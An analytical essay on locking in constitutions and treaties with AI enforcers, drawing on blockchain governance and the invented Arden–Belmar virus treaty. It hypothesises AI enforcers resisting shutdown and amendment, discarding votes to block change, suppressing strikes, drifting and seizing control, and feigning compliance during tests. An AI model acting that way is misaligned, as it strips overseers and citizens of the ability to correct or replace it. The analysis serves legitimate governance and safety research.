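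Recording a constitution's fingerprint wouldn't fix how the AI reads the text. Two models could read the same text and reach opposite verdicts. Recording the weights as well would settle which model was the official reader. The institution could even remove all randomness, so that independent computers could rerun each ruling and get the same answer. But a ruling can be reproducible without anyone having foreseen it. The AI's answer about the 10,000 digital voters would be the same on every computer, and the founders might still be appalled by it.

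A ledger also can't make anyone act on what it records. If the fingerprints stopped matching, people would know that something had changed, but the changed AI might control the police. The ledger needs maintenance too. If founders signed their constitution with today's cryptography, someone would need to sign it again with a newer method before the old one failed. Otherwise, a forger might later produce a rival version that looked just as authentic.

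### Whether a malfunction would be a way out

After a fault in The DAO's code, developers, miners and exchanges were able to step in and reverse its effects. No one can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so its users can only withdraw their funds, as they always could. People living under a self-sufficient enforcer would be worse off than users of either system, because they would have no operators to turn to and might have no equivalent of the withdrawal function.

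Tampering with rules usually helps whoever does it. In May 2023 an attacker used a malicious proposal to take over the voting system through which token holders managed parts of Tornado Cash. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reports that the attacker created 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones. The old rules were no longer binding, but ordinary token holders had less say than before. They regained control only after the attacker proposed returning it.

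Much the same goes for AI. Finnveden and colleagues think that failed alignment would probably leave misaligned AI in charge, not people. They are writing about failure at the start, but the argument seems at least as strong for an enforcer that drifts later, since by then it would already control the weapons and factories. The Janissaries were human enforcers whose loyalty drifted. They were a corps of enslaved soldiers, many of them taken as boys from Christian families, whom the Ottoman sultans trained to be loyal to the sultan alone. In 1622 they deposed Osman II, who was killed soon afterwards, and put his uncle on the throne without giving the sultan's subjects a vote.

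The argument is less convincing for a partial failure. If only half the copies drifted, the two sides might compete for human support, and people could bargain with them. People might also get caught in a war between them. A bug that stopped every copy at once would give people a better chance of regaining control. They would have until the backups restarted, which could be hours, to take over the power stations and disarm the robots. They would probably need to have prepared without the enforcer noticing.

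People might also welcome some kinds of drift. An enforcer that became more lenient, or came to accept a sound moral argument against its own constitution, could free people whom its founders had meant to bind forever. But nothing makes such drift more likely than drift towards cruelty, unless there are moral truths that a thoughtful AI tends to find. The founders' safeguards would also work against both kinds of drift.

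If an enforcer's aims drifted unpredictably over thousands of years, many outcomes would become possible again, so the order it enforces would no longer count as locked in. But its subjects would still have no say in which outcome they got.

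## Amendment powers, delays and expiry dates

Founders who want people to keep a say in their own future can include an *amendment power*, a right for named parties to change the arrangement. Several escape routes on blockchains were accidental. Nobody designed The DAO's withdrawal function to let rescuers drain the fund, and The DAO's terms gave nobody a right to a hard fork. Arbitrum's Security Council, by contrast, used a power that the network's rules had given it. A capable AI enforcer would probably find and close most accidental routes, so deliberate ones could matter more than they have on blockchains.

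### Upgrades and emergency powers

Programmers usually make a smart contract changeable by splitting it in two. As *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) explains, users deal with a front contract that stores the address of a second contract and runs its code. An upgrade replaces that address, which puts the same balances under new rules without changing the code of either contract. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that only 3% of contracts in a dataset of 44 million were upgradeable, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the money those contracts hold.

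The power to replace the address may belong to voters, a group of keyholders or a single account. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) calls it a sign of bad governance if one account controls a program with thousands of users. Small groups act much faster than voters, though. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied 52 interventions, most of them responses to thefts. Fixed groups of keyholders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain the problem and councils took 60 to 90 minutes, while votes took days or weeks.

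Elem and Talmon weigh speed against trust in a simple model:

Expected cost = standing cost + Σ (probability of each emergency) × (time to contain it × damage per hour + disruption to bystanders)

The standing cost arises because users may trust a network less when somebody can override it, even if nobody ever does. Suppose there is a 10% chance this year of a theft that drains $1 million an hour. If keyholders can stop it in half an hour, the expected loss is $50,000. If a vote takes a week, the expected loss is $16.8 million. Ignoring the disruption, the keyholders are the better choice unless their standing cost is at least $16.75 million higher than the vote's. Elem and Talmon admit that nobody can estimate such costs with much confidence. Under an AI-enforced constitution, the standing cost would include the risk that somebody used an emergency power to seize control, which is even harder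 to estimate.

One response is to limit what the power can do. In his July 2016 essay, Buterin described plans for curators who could rescue a fund from an attack but could do at most moderate damage on their own. He compared this to research on AI that people can safely interrupt. Similarly, a power to halt an AI enforcer is less dangerous than a power to give it new orders, though halting it at the wrong moment could still help an invader.

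### What a delay makes possible

Buterin also observed in that essay that the proposed hard fork could rescue The DAO's money only because the fund's rules imposed a long delay on every action. Without that delay, the attacker could have withdrawn and spent the ether before Ethereum's users had agreed on this unplanned remedy or written the software for it.

Many projects now use delays to protect users from bad upgrades. The design in *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (2026) gives people time to take part before anyone counts the votes and limits how long a vote can last. After approval, a further wait (a timelock) lets users prepare for the change. These periods have to be long enough for people to use them. A node operator interviewed for *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025) complained about two-hour votes, which people missed if they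 were asleep.

A timelock stops a bad change only if somebody notices the problem during the wait and has the authority to cancel or veto the change, as Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematizing DAO Governance*. The DAO's investors had no such authority, but Ethereum's operators could change the system underneath the fund. A self-sufficient enforcer would have no operators who could do this. If it announced every new decree 90 days in advance but nobody had a veto, people would learn of bad decrees sooner but couldn't stop them.

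Delays also slow good changes, including the repeal of a harmful rule. Founders could partly avoid this by making rules quick to suspend and slow to add.

### Amendment under an AI enforcer

*AGI and Lock-in*, from Forethought, suggests that it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Finnveden and colleagues add that this might require some of the same procedures as locking in particular values. Even if voters could change any law, the voting system itself would be locked in, and the AI would have to prevent coups and protect elections, possibly for thousands of years.

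Finnveden and colleagues also describe a more gradual path. A group that wasn't sure of its values could first make society secure and then reflect for centuries, becoming less and less likely to change course. Its values might eventually become stable without people deciding at any one moment to fix them. The plan is attractive if people really do reflect, but they might not notice if the chance to change course disappeared before they had finished.

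In "How to Make the Future Better", an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people reauthorise them, for example every 20 years. The limit could also be an amount of computation, which might make sense if AI thinks so fast that 20 years bring centuries' worth of change. But whoever controlled the computers could then bring the expiry date forward or delay it. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation." MacAskill notes that this argument wouldn't apply to an immortal generation, but he suspects that over long enough periods we should treat a person's future self as somebody else.

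MacAskill's historical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and the new agreements came into force four years later. He thinks temporary terms are especially suitable where we don't yet know enough to decide well, as with rights for AI systems or the ownership of resources in space.

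Some rules can also be made harder to amend than others. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes this for buildings where AI agents act for landlords, tenants and the electricity grid. In his worked example, an office should stay between 21 and 26 degrees. The tenants' agent may agree to one degree more in return for payment, but exceeding 28 degrees requires notice, the consent of every class of party and human approval. A separate system checks each plan before it reaches the equipment. It rejects a plan predicted to reach 27.5 degrees, because the temperature could be 28.7 with a 1.2-degree margin for error. It accepts the operator's revised plan, which peaks at 26.7 degrees, or 27.9 with the margin.

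Ghoroghi offers a test for which rules to make hard to change. A rule belongs in the protected tier if the worst harm that could follow from letting the parties present amend it freely is greater than the worst harm that rigidity and delay could cause. The harm from easy amendment typically falls on absent people, such as future occupants, who can't object when others bargain away their comfort.

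This is a good test, but founders may not apply it. The US Constitution of 1787 could generally be amended, but it forbade any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. This extra protection benefited slaveholding states that had helped negotiate the Constitution and harmed people who had no part in the negotiations. The time limit still mattered, because Congress banned the imports from 1 January 1808, the first day it could.

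### Who decides whether an amendment is valid

Suppose an AI-enforced constitution allows any amendment that two-thirds of voters freely support, and 70 of every 100 voters choose to disband the robot army. If the enforcer decided that propaganda had misled 11 of those 70 and discarded their votes, 59 of the remaining 89 votes would be in favor, which is just under two-thirds. The enforcer would have blocked the amendment without openly defying the constitution.

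People have used similar tricks. In March 1933 Hitler's government wanted an Enabling Act that would let it make laws without parliament, including laws that violated the constitution. Passing it required two-thirds of deputies to attend and two-thirds of those present to vote in favour. To prevent a boycott, the Nazis and their allies changed the rules so that deputies who stayed away without an accepted excuse counted as present. Hermann Göring, who presided over the chamber, decided which excuses to accept.

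Founders could leave less to judgement by using a mechanical rule, such as a count of signatures that anyone can check. But that rule would also count a signature given at gunpoint. An enforcer allowed to reject coerced signatures could also reject genuine ones, so founders would have to decide which mistake they feared more.

Ghoroghi treats the checking system in his buildings as fallible. It has to log its decisions, and people can appeal to human adjudicators. He points out that wrongly allowing a plan is easier to detect than wrongly blocking one, because thermometers will show the result of a plan that goes ahead, but nobody can measure what a blocked plan would have done. The same would be true of constitutional amendments, since an enforcer that refused to disband its army could always claim that disbanding it would have led to disaster.

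A body separate from the enforcer could certify the vote instead, and the founders could train the enforcer to accept that body's certificate without reconsidering the merits. But no court could overpower the enforcer, so the certificate would have force only because the enforcer had been trained to obey it.

### Capturing the people with the power to amend

Even if the enforcer counts votes fairly, the voters may not be free or representative. Madhwal and colleagues measured voting power in 52 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), token-holder organisations of which The DAO was an early example. Members can delegate their votes to a representative. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42% of all delegated votes and the ten largest held about 98%. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the comparison was possible, the largest delegate alone could meet the minimum turnout. An attacker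 might therefore need to bribe or threaten only a few people, although meeting a turnout requirement isn't the same as winning, and these figures don't show that anyone had captured the organisations.

There are even fewer keyholders. In October 2024 an attacker compromised the devices that held signing keys for the lending project Radiant Capital and took $50 million.

The Enabling Act shows how coercion can satisfy a supermajority rule. The government had arrested many opposition deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers stood inside the building during the vote. Only the 94 Social Democrats present voted against the act.

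AI could allow subtler methods. MacAskill expects that people under a future dictatorship would be more likely to support their ruler than to secretly hate him, because the ruler could design the beings who made up the population. The ruler could then be sure of winning any vote without threatening anyone. Even without a dictator, digital beings with voting rights could soon outnumber biological humans, so whoever decided which digital beings to create could influence every later amendment.

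Giving more people the power to amend makes bribery and threats harder, but it doesn't prevent the government from designing the voters' opinions. The founders would also have to protect the voters' independence, for instance by forbidding such manipulation, and that rule would have to be very hard to amend.

### When the expiry date arrives

An expiry date on a rule ends it, while an expiry date on the power to change the rule leaves it fixed. The exchange Balancer gave developers a limited period in which they could pause some of its trading pools, after which the code would run without intervention. When an attacker exploited a bug in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools but not the older ones, whose period had ended. Elem and Talmon recommend that such powers expire only after the code has passed specific security tests, and that councils be reauthorised regularly.

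However, renewal can become routine. Israel has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948, and Elem and Talmon note that some Israeli laws depend on the declaration, so legislators have a reason to keep it. An AI-enforced order that ran hospitals and banks would be at least as awkward to let lapse. Rulers can also use the time before their powers expire to guarantee renewal. The Enabling Act was due to expire in 1937, but by then every deputy had entered parliament on a list the Nazis controlled, and they renewed it.

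Rulers can ignore an expiry date. In the Roman historian Livy's account, a commission of ten men took power in 450 BC to write laws and stayed in office after their year was up. They resigned only after soldiers and common people had left the city in protest. A self-sufficient AI enforcer wouldn't need soldiers or workers, so a protest like that wouldn't make it give up power. An expiry date would bind it only if it still aimed to respect the date when that day came.

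Founders could keep the enforcer from becoming self-sufficient, for example by designing its weapons to stop working unless an elected body supplied a new code every year. The expiry date would then be enforceable for as long as this lock held, but an enforcer trying to stay in power could spend the year looking for a way to remove the lock.

An enforcer that stood down on its expiry date would create another problem, because somebody else would immediately have to take control of its robots. MacAskill warns that people might spend enormous resources competing for influence when an agreement came up for renewal. The founders would at least need to specify who would take over if nobody agreed on new terms.

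### The case against easy amendment

A threat deters people less if they expect to escape it. Suppose a governor could gain 100 by seizing a minority's land and would face a fine of 300. The fine should deter him if he is certain he will have to pay it. But if he thinks there is a 70% chance that his supporters will amend the law and cancel the fine, the expected fine is only 90, and the seizure looks worthwhile. The same is true for any chance of cancellation above two-thirds.

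A right that a simple majority can remove gives a minority little protection against that majority. The minority may also have made sacrifices in return for the right, such as giving up its weapons. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival groups might agree more easily if AI could enforce a compromise. But a group that expected to be outvoted later would have much less reason to accept a compromise that voters could amend.

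Some rules also have to work every time. A later vote to restore a ban on a weapon that could end civilisation would not help if the weapon had already been used.

Making a commitment harder to undo doesn't always make people more willing to enter it. Countries were more willing to cooperate on Intelsat, for example, because the arrangement was temporary. The United States was far ahead in satellite technology, and other countries presumably expected to bargain from a stronger position later. A party that expects to gain strength has reason to prefer temporary terms, while one that expects to lose it will want permanent ones.

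### Why AI might honour an amendment better than code

Blockchain code carries out any instruction that meets its formal conditions, so it would install an upgrade approved with stolen keys just as it would install one that every user wanted. An AI enforcer could ask the keyholders whether they had meant to sign, look for signs of blackmail and refuse to count absent deputies as present.

An AI enforcer might also give up power more reliably than human rulers, who have personal reasons to stay in office. Finnveden and colleagues point out that most people will always have other desires, such as survival and status, while designers might be able to build AI that pursues its assigned goal more single-mindedly. If that goal included respect for amendments, the AI would give up power on the appointed day. This argument is strong because the faithfulness that would make a permanent constitution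 so hard to escape would also make an amendment clause dependable.

But the founders would have to state the goal carefully. Suppose the original constitution bans a religion and voters later try to repeal the ban. An AI that aimed to enforce the original text might try to stop them. The AI would need to aim instead at enforcing the constitution as validly amended. AI researchers call a related property corrigibility, which MacAskill describes as an AI being "ok with (some) humans meddling with it". The founders would need to specify which humans, since an AI that accepted changes from anybody would also accept them from a usurper.

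Safeguards against drift could also interfere with valid amendments. An original AI restarted after 300 years of such amendments to check on its successors might conclude that they had all drifted. To avoid this mistake, it would have to know the amendment procedure and see trustworthy records of every vote. A forger who could alter those records might convince it that the voters had approved a coup.

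### When to make amendment easy

If the enforcer doesn't follow the amendment clause, it hardly matters how easy amendment is on paper. If it does, how hard amendment should be depends on who would suffer from a mistake and whether they could correct it. Voters who dislike a tax can repeal it, so there is little reason to entrench the rate. A high threshold makes sense for amending bans on torture and extermination, even though it might occasionally block a reasonable change, because the victims may be few or unable to vote, and reversing the change later can't undo the harm.

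Rules should also be easier to revise when the founders know less about what they are regulating. Founders who write rules for digital minds before any exist, for example, will probably get some of those rules wrong. Easy revision is riskier where a small group could take control of the vote, so there the founders might require approval from several independent bodies and a long wait before a change takes effect.

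The founders could test whether the enforcer respected the amendment clause before they depended on it. While people could still switch the enforcer off, voters could repeal a rule it had strong reasons to keep, such as one that gave it control of a weapon, and see whether it complied. Refusal would be clear evidence that the clause didn't work, but compliance would be weaker evidence that it did, because an AI that meant to ignore later amendments would have good reason to obey this one.

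## A worked case: an AI-enforced treaty that both sides regret

Two states that both regret a treaty can normally sign another one to end it. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, quoted in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all consent. Advanced AI might take that option away. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that two countries could bind their automated militaries to an agreement, or have independent "treaty bots" enforce it. They could set it up to last indefinitely, "even if both parties came to regret" it.

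This situation would be stranger than any of the blockchain cases, because neither of the states that made the rule would still want it. After the DAO attack, at least the thief wanted the result to stand.

### How two states could bind their machines

States have good reason to want a stronger kind of promise. According to standard theories of international relations, as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* summarises them, nations can't avoid conflict indefinitely, mainly because they can't reliably commit to peace. Many existing treaties do little to make commitments reliable, and Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* makes the basic case for binding deals, that each party improves its prospects by its own standards. But each party makes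 that judgement when it signs, and its view of its own interests can change.

The article *Treaty-Following AI* describes an AI agent that obeys its government except where an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent would look for clauses that its plan might violate, work out what they mean and estimate how likely a breach is. If the risk was above an agreed limit, it would refuse. The agent would therefore refuse a general's order to carry out a banned attack, without the need for a foreign inspector on site. This matters because states have often resisted inspections that could expose their secrets.

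Each state would still need to verify the other's AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses "verification" for any process or tool that makes one party more confident that the other is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to destroy them. The rivals would have to believe that every AI system they knew about was safe and that there were no secret ones, and both are hard to show. Safety training is easy to undo, so a model that passed inspection might behave differently the next day. A compliant model might also help build a noncompliant successor or invent a weapon that works without AI.

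Some checks look more achievable. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules about AI in data centres within a few years. One scheme would need special hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified facility to run checks without revealing secrets. Robots scattered across a country would presumably be harder to check.

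Two governments that both regret a treaty could get stuck in it only if machines enforce it rather than just verify compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes agreements in which hardware only verifies compliance from those in which it enforces a shared set of rules. When the hardware only verifies, states have to punish violations themselves, for example by ceasing to comply, so two governments that both wanted out would not punish each other.

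### The virus treaty

The following case is an invented illustration, not a forecast. Two rival states, Arden and Belmar, are afraid of each other's biological weapons, so they sign a treaty with three terms:

1. Neither state may make or import more than 10 grams of engineered virus a year, for any purpose.
2. All military and police AI in both states will prevent violations in either one, and will stop anyone from disabling it.
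3. The treaty is permanent. It has no withdrawal clause, and the AI must ignore any later agreement to change or end it.

Together the two states are strong enough to impose the same cap on every other country, so none of them can supply what the two states can't make.

Thirty years later, doctors discover that an engineered virus can repair the gene behind a fatal disease. One treatment takes 10 milligrams, and 200,000 people in the two countries need it each year. Treating them all would take 2 kilograms of virus, but the cap allows enough for only 1,000 people. Both governments now want to raise the cap to 3 kilograms.

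### The treaty as a smart contract

Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, examined a blockchain treaty between two nations on the brink of war and found it was essentially an escrow account, in which a third party holds money until it is clear under the terms who should get it. The program can pay out only what the states have deposited, and it needs an oracle that both trust. States have used ordinary escrow for such deposits. In 2024 dollars, Iran deposited $3.95 billion in 1981 under the Algiers Accords, and Libya deposited $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank in 2003 to get sanctions over the Pan Am 103 bombing lifted.

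Suppose Arden and Belmar each deposit $5 billion in ether, and a joint team of inspectors reports violations. A state that exceeds the cap forfeits its deposit to the other. Once both governments regret the treaty, they can open their virus factories on the same day. The inspectors report them both, each state receives the other's $5 billion, and neither loses anything. The governments could also pay back any mistaken payment themselves, or tell the inspectors, who work for them, to report nothing.

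A harsher contract might destroy forfeited deposits. The two states would then lose $10 billion between them, or about $50,000 for each of the 199,000 additional patients they could treat in the first year. They would pay this only once, and health systems already pay over $2 million per patient for some gene therapies, so the states would probably accept the loss.

Larger deposits would deter them more, but Patell and Guest point out that a sum that is large today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. They suggest, speculatively, depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Even then, the contract could make the factories expensive but couldn't close them.

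### An AI that officials can switch off

Now suppose AI enforces the treaty, but officials in each country can switch off their own systems. *Treaty-Following AI* assumes something similar, noting that AI agents depend completely on the state's computers and that the state should be able to halt them at a moment's notice.

If the governments announced the new cap and started building factories, the AI would recognise the planned violation, refuse to guard the sites and send police robots to close them. Officials would then switch it off, install a version with the higher cap and restart it. The treaty requires the AI to stop anyone from disabling it, but enforcement would fail at this step because the AI has no means of keeping itself running.

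The governments would still have to trust each other during the change, because the country that switched off its forces first would be exposed until the other followed. They could deal with this by updating a tenth of their forces at a time while inspectors from both sides watched.

### An AI that controls the weapons but needs workers

The founders might have removed the off switches because they worried that a faction would seize them. In this version, the AI controls every armed robot, but people still run the power stations and make the chips. Say the AI has enough backup fuel for 14 days and enough spare chips for five years, and depends on 40,000 power workers in the two countries.

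The governments can't give the AI orders about the cap, but they can ask the workers to cut off its electricity. The AI would probably find out before the strike began, arrest the organisers and put armed robots in the control rooms. Unlike ordinary rebels, the governments could call for the strike openly, pay the strikers and promise them legal protection. The AI would also struggle to replace 40,000 people in 14 days. But the strikers' families and hospitals would lose power too, and the robots might force enough people back to work.

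Refusing to make chips would be less painful, but the AI would keep running for five years on the chips it has in stock. By then, almost a million patients would have missed treatment, and the AI might have learned to make its own chips.

The strike would end the enforcement if it cut off the AI's electricity, but it would fail if the workers gave in first. The outcome would depend largely on how much force the AI would use. The treaty sets no limit on force, and the strike would have a much better chance if the treaty had forbidden the AI to injure strikers. A failed strike would give the AI a strong reason to automate the power stations, because the next strike might succeed.

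### A self-sufficient AI

If robots already run the power stations and chip factories, a strike by human workers has no effect. The governments can sign a joint declaration, but they can't switch the AI off and have no army that could defeat it. Their plan fails after they agree on it, because nobody able to carry it out takes orders from either government on this subject.

The AI would know why the two countries wanted a higher cap. It might conclude that the founders would have allowed one if they had known about the medicine. But its goal is to enforce the text, which caps production "for any purpose" and requires the AI to ignore later agreements. It would let the countries make 10 grams of virus a year, and it would dismantle any equipment meant to make more.

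Arden and Belmar could otherwise govern themselves, provided that they didn't build forces that could threaten the AI. They could also look for treatments that the treaty permitted. If doctors reduced the dose to 1 milligram, the cap would cover 10,000 patients a year. Chemists might deliver the gene in droplets of fat instead of a virus. That could eventually save nearly everyone, but only because the founders happened not to ban this method.

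### Changing one assumption at a time

The table compares the original case with three variations. In the last row, both governments still regret the cap, but the AI has different instructions.

| Assumption | AI with an off switch | AI that needs workers | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments regret the cap | They raise it | Depends on the strike | Cap stays |
| Only Arden regrets it | Arden can leave but may face a war | Cap probably stays | Cap stays |
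| The public objects, but the governments don't | Cap stays unless voters replace the governments | Depends on the strike, which the governments would oppose | Cap stays |
| The AI serves both parties' considered wishes | They raise it | They raise it | They raise it |

**Only Arden regrets the cap.** Suppose most of the patients live in Arden, and Belmar still worries more about weapons. Under the smart contract, Arden could leave by forfeiting its $5 billion. Leaving would be harder under treaty law. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention normally gives a state no right to withdraw on its own. Article 62 makes an exception for a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary relied partly on new environmental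 knowledge when it tried to justify ending a 1977 treaty about dams on the Danube. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, saying that such developments were not completely unforeseen. An argument based on new medical knowledge might fail for Arden too.

If Arden had an off switch, it could ignore the law, but Belmar's AI would still be running and might attack the factories. If the AI needed workers, Arden's strikers could shut down only the data centres in Arden. An enforcer that resisted Arden would be serving the treaty's purpose, since Belmar had given up its own weapons in return for that protection.

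**The public objects, but the governments don't.** The governments may have come to like robots that obey them on everything except the virus cap, because such robots make them less dependent on public support. Officials control the off switch, so it would help the public only if people could replace those officials. Fair elections might allow this within a few years. Without them, the public would have to rely on the power workers, who would now face opposition from the governments as well as the AI.

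**The AI serves the parties' considered wishes.** The founders leave out the instruction to ignore later agreements and instead tell the AI to do what both parties want after careful thought. The AI might check that neither government had threatened the other and that both understood the danger of weapons. It might also ask them to confirm their decision a year later. It would then let the factories open but keep watching for weapons. This works even if the AI is self-sufficient, because nobody has to overpower it.

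### Why the instruction matters most

Of these assumptions, the AI's instruction matters most. An AI instructed to serve the governments' joint wishes would release them only if both agreed. An off switch would also free them, but it would let either one leave without the other's consent, which they signed the treaty to prevent. The AI's self-sufficiency matters mainly because it means a bad instruction can't be corrected.

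A joint exit is also close to what treaty law already provides. Finke examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover withdrawal by one state. The Vienna Convention also requires interpreters to take account of later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply these ordinary rules, though it leaves open when a treaty should allow withdrawal. An AI that applied all of treaty law would probably accept the higher cap. But if the founders trained the AI on the treaty's text without the law around it, they could trap themselves by accident.

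They might also do it deliberately. If Arden became much stronger than Belmar, it could threaten Belmar into "agreeing" to raise the cap. Arden would gain nothing from such a threat if no agreement could change the treaty. An AI that checked for coercion might still miss it. People in other countries also have an interest in the cap, because a plague could kill them too, and the two governments might ignore that interest when changing their minds.

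These are serious arguments for making a ban on biological weapons very hard to lift, but they are much weaker for a cap that also covers medicine. The founders adopted that cap before they knew what the medicine could do. Patell and Guest warn that the technology that could lock in a principle such as respect for other states' sovereignty could also lock in poorly chosen or malicious ones.

Telling the AI to serve the parties' considered wishes has its own problems. If "party" means the government, the instruction doesn't help a public that objects when its government doesn't. If it means the people, the AI might have to overrule both governments. An AI that thought both sides were making a terrible mistake could also keep telling them to reconsider. The founders could prevent this with a deadline, for example by requiring the AI to accept any change that both parliaments approve twice,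 a year apart.
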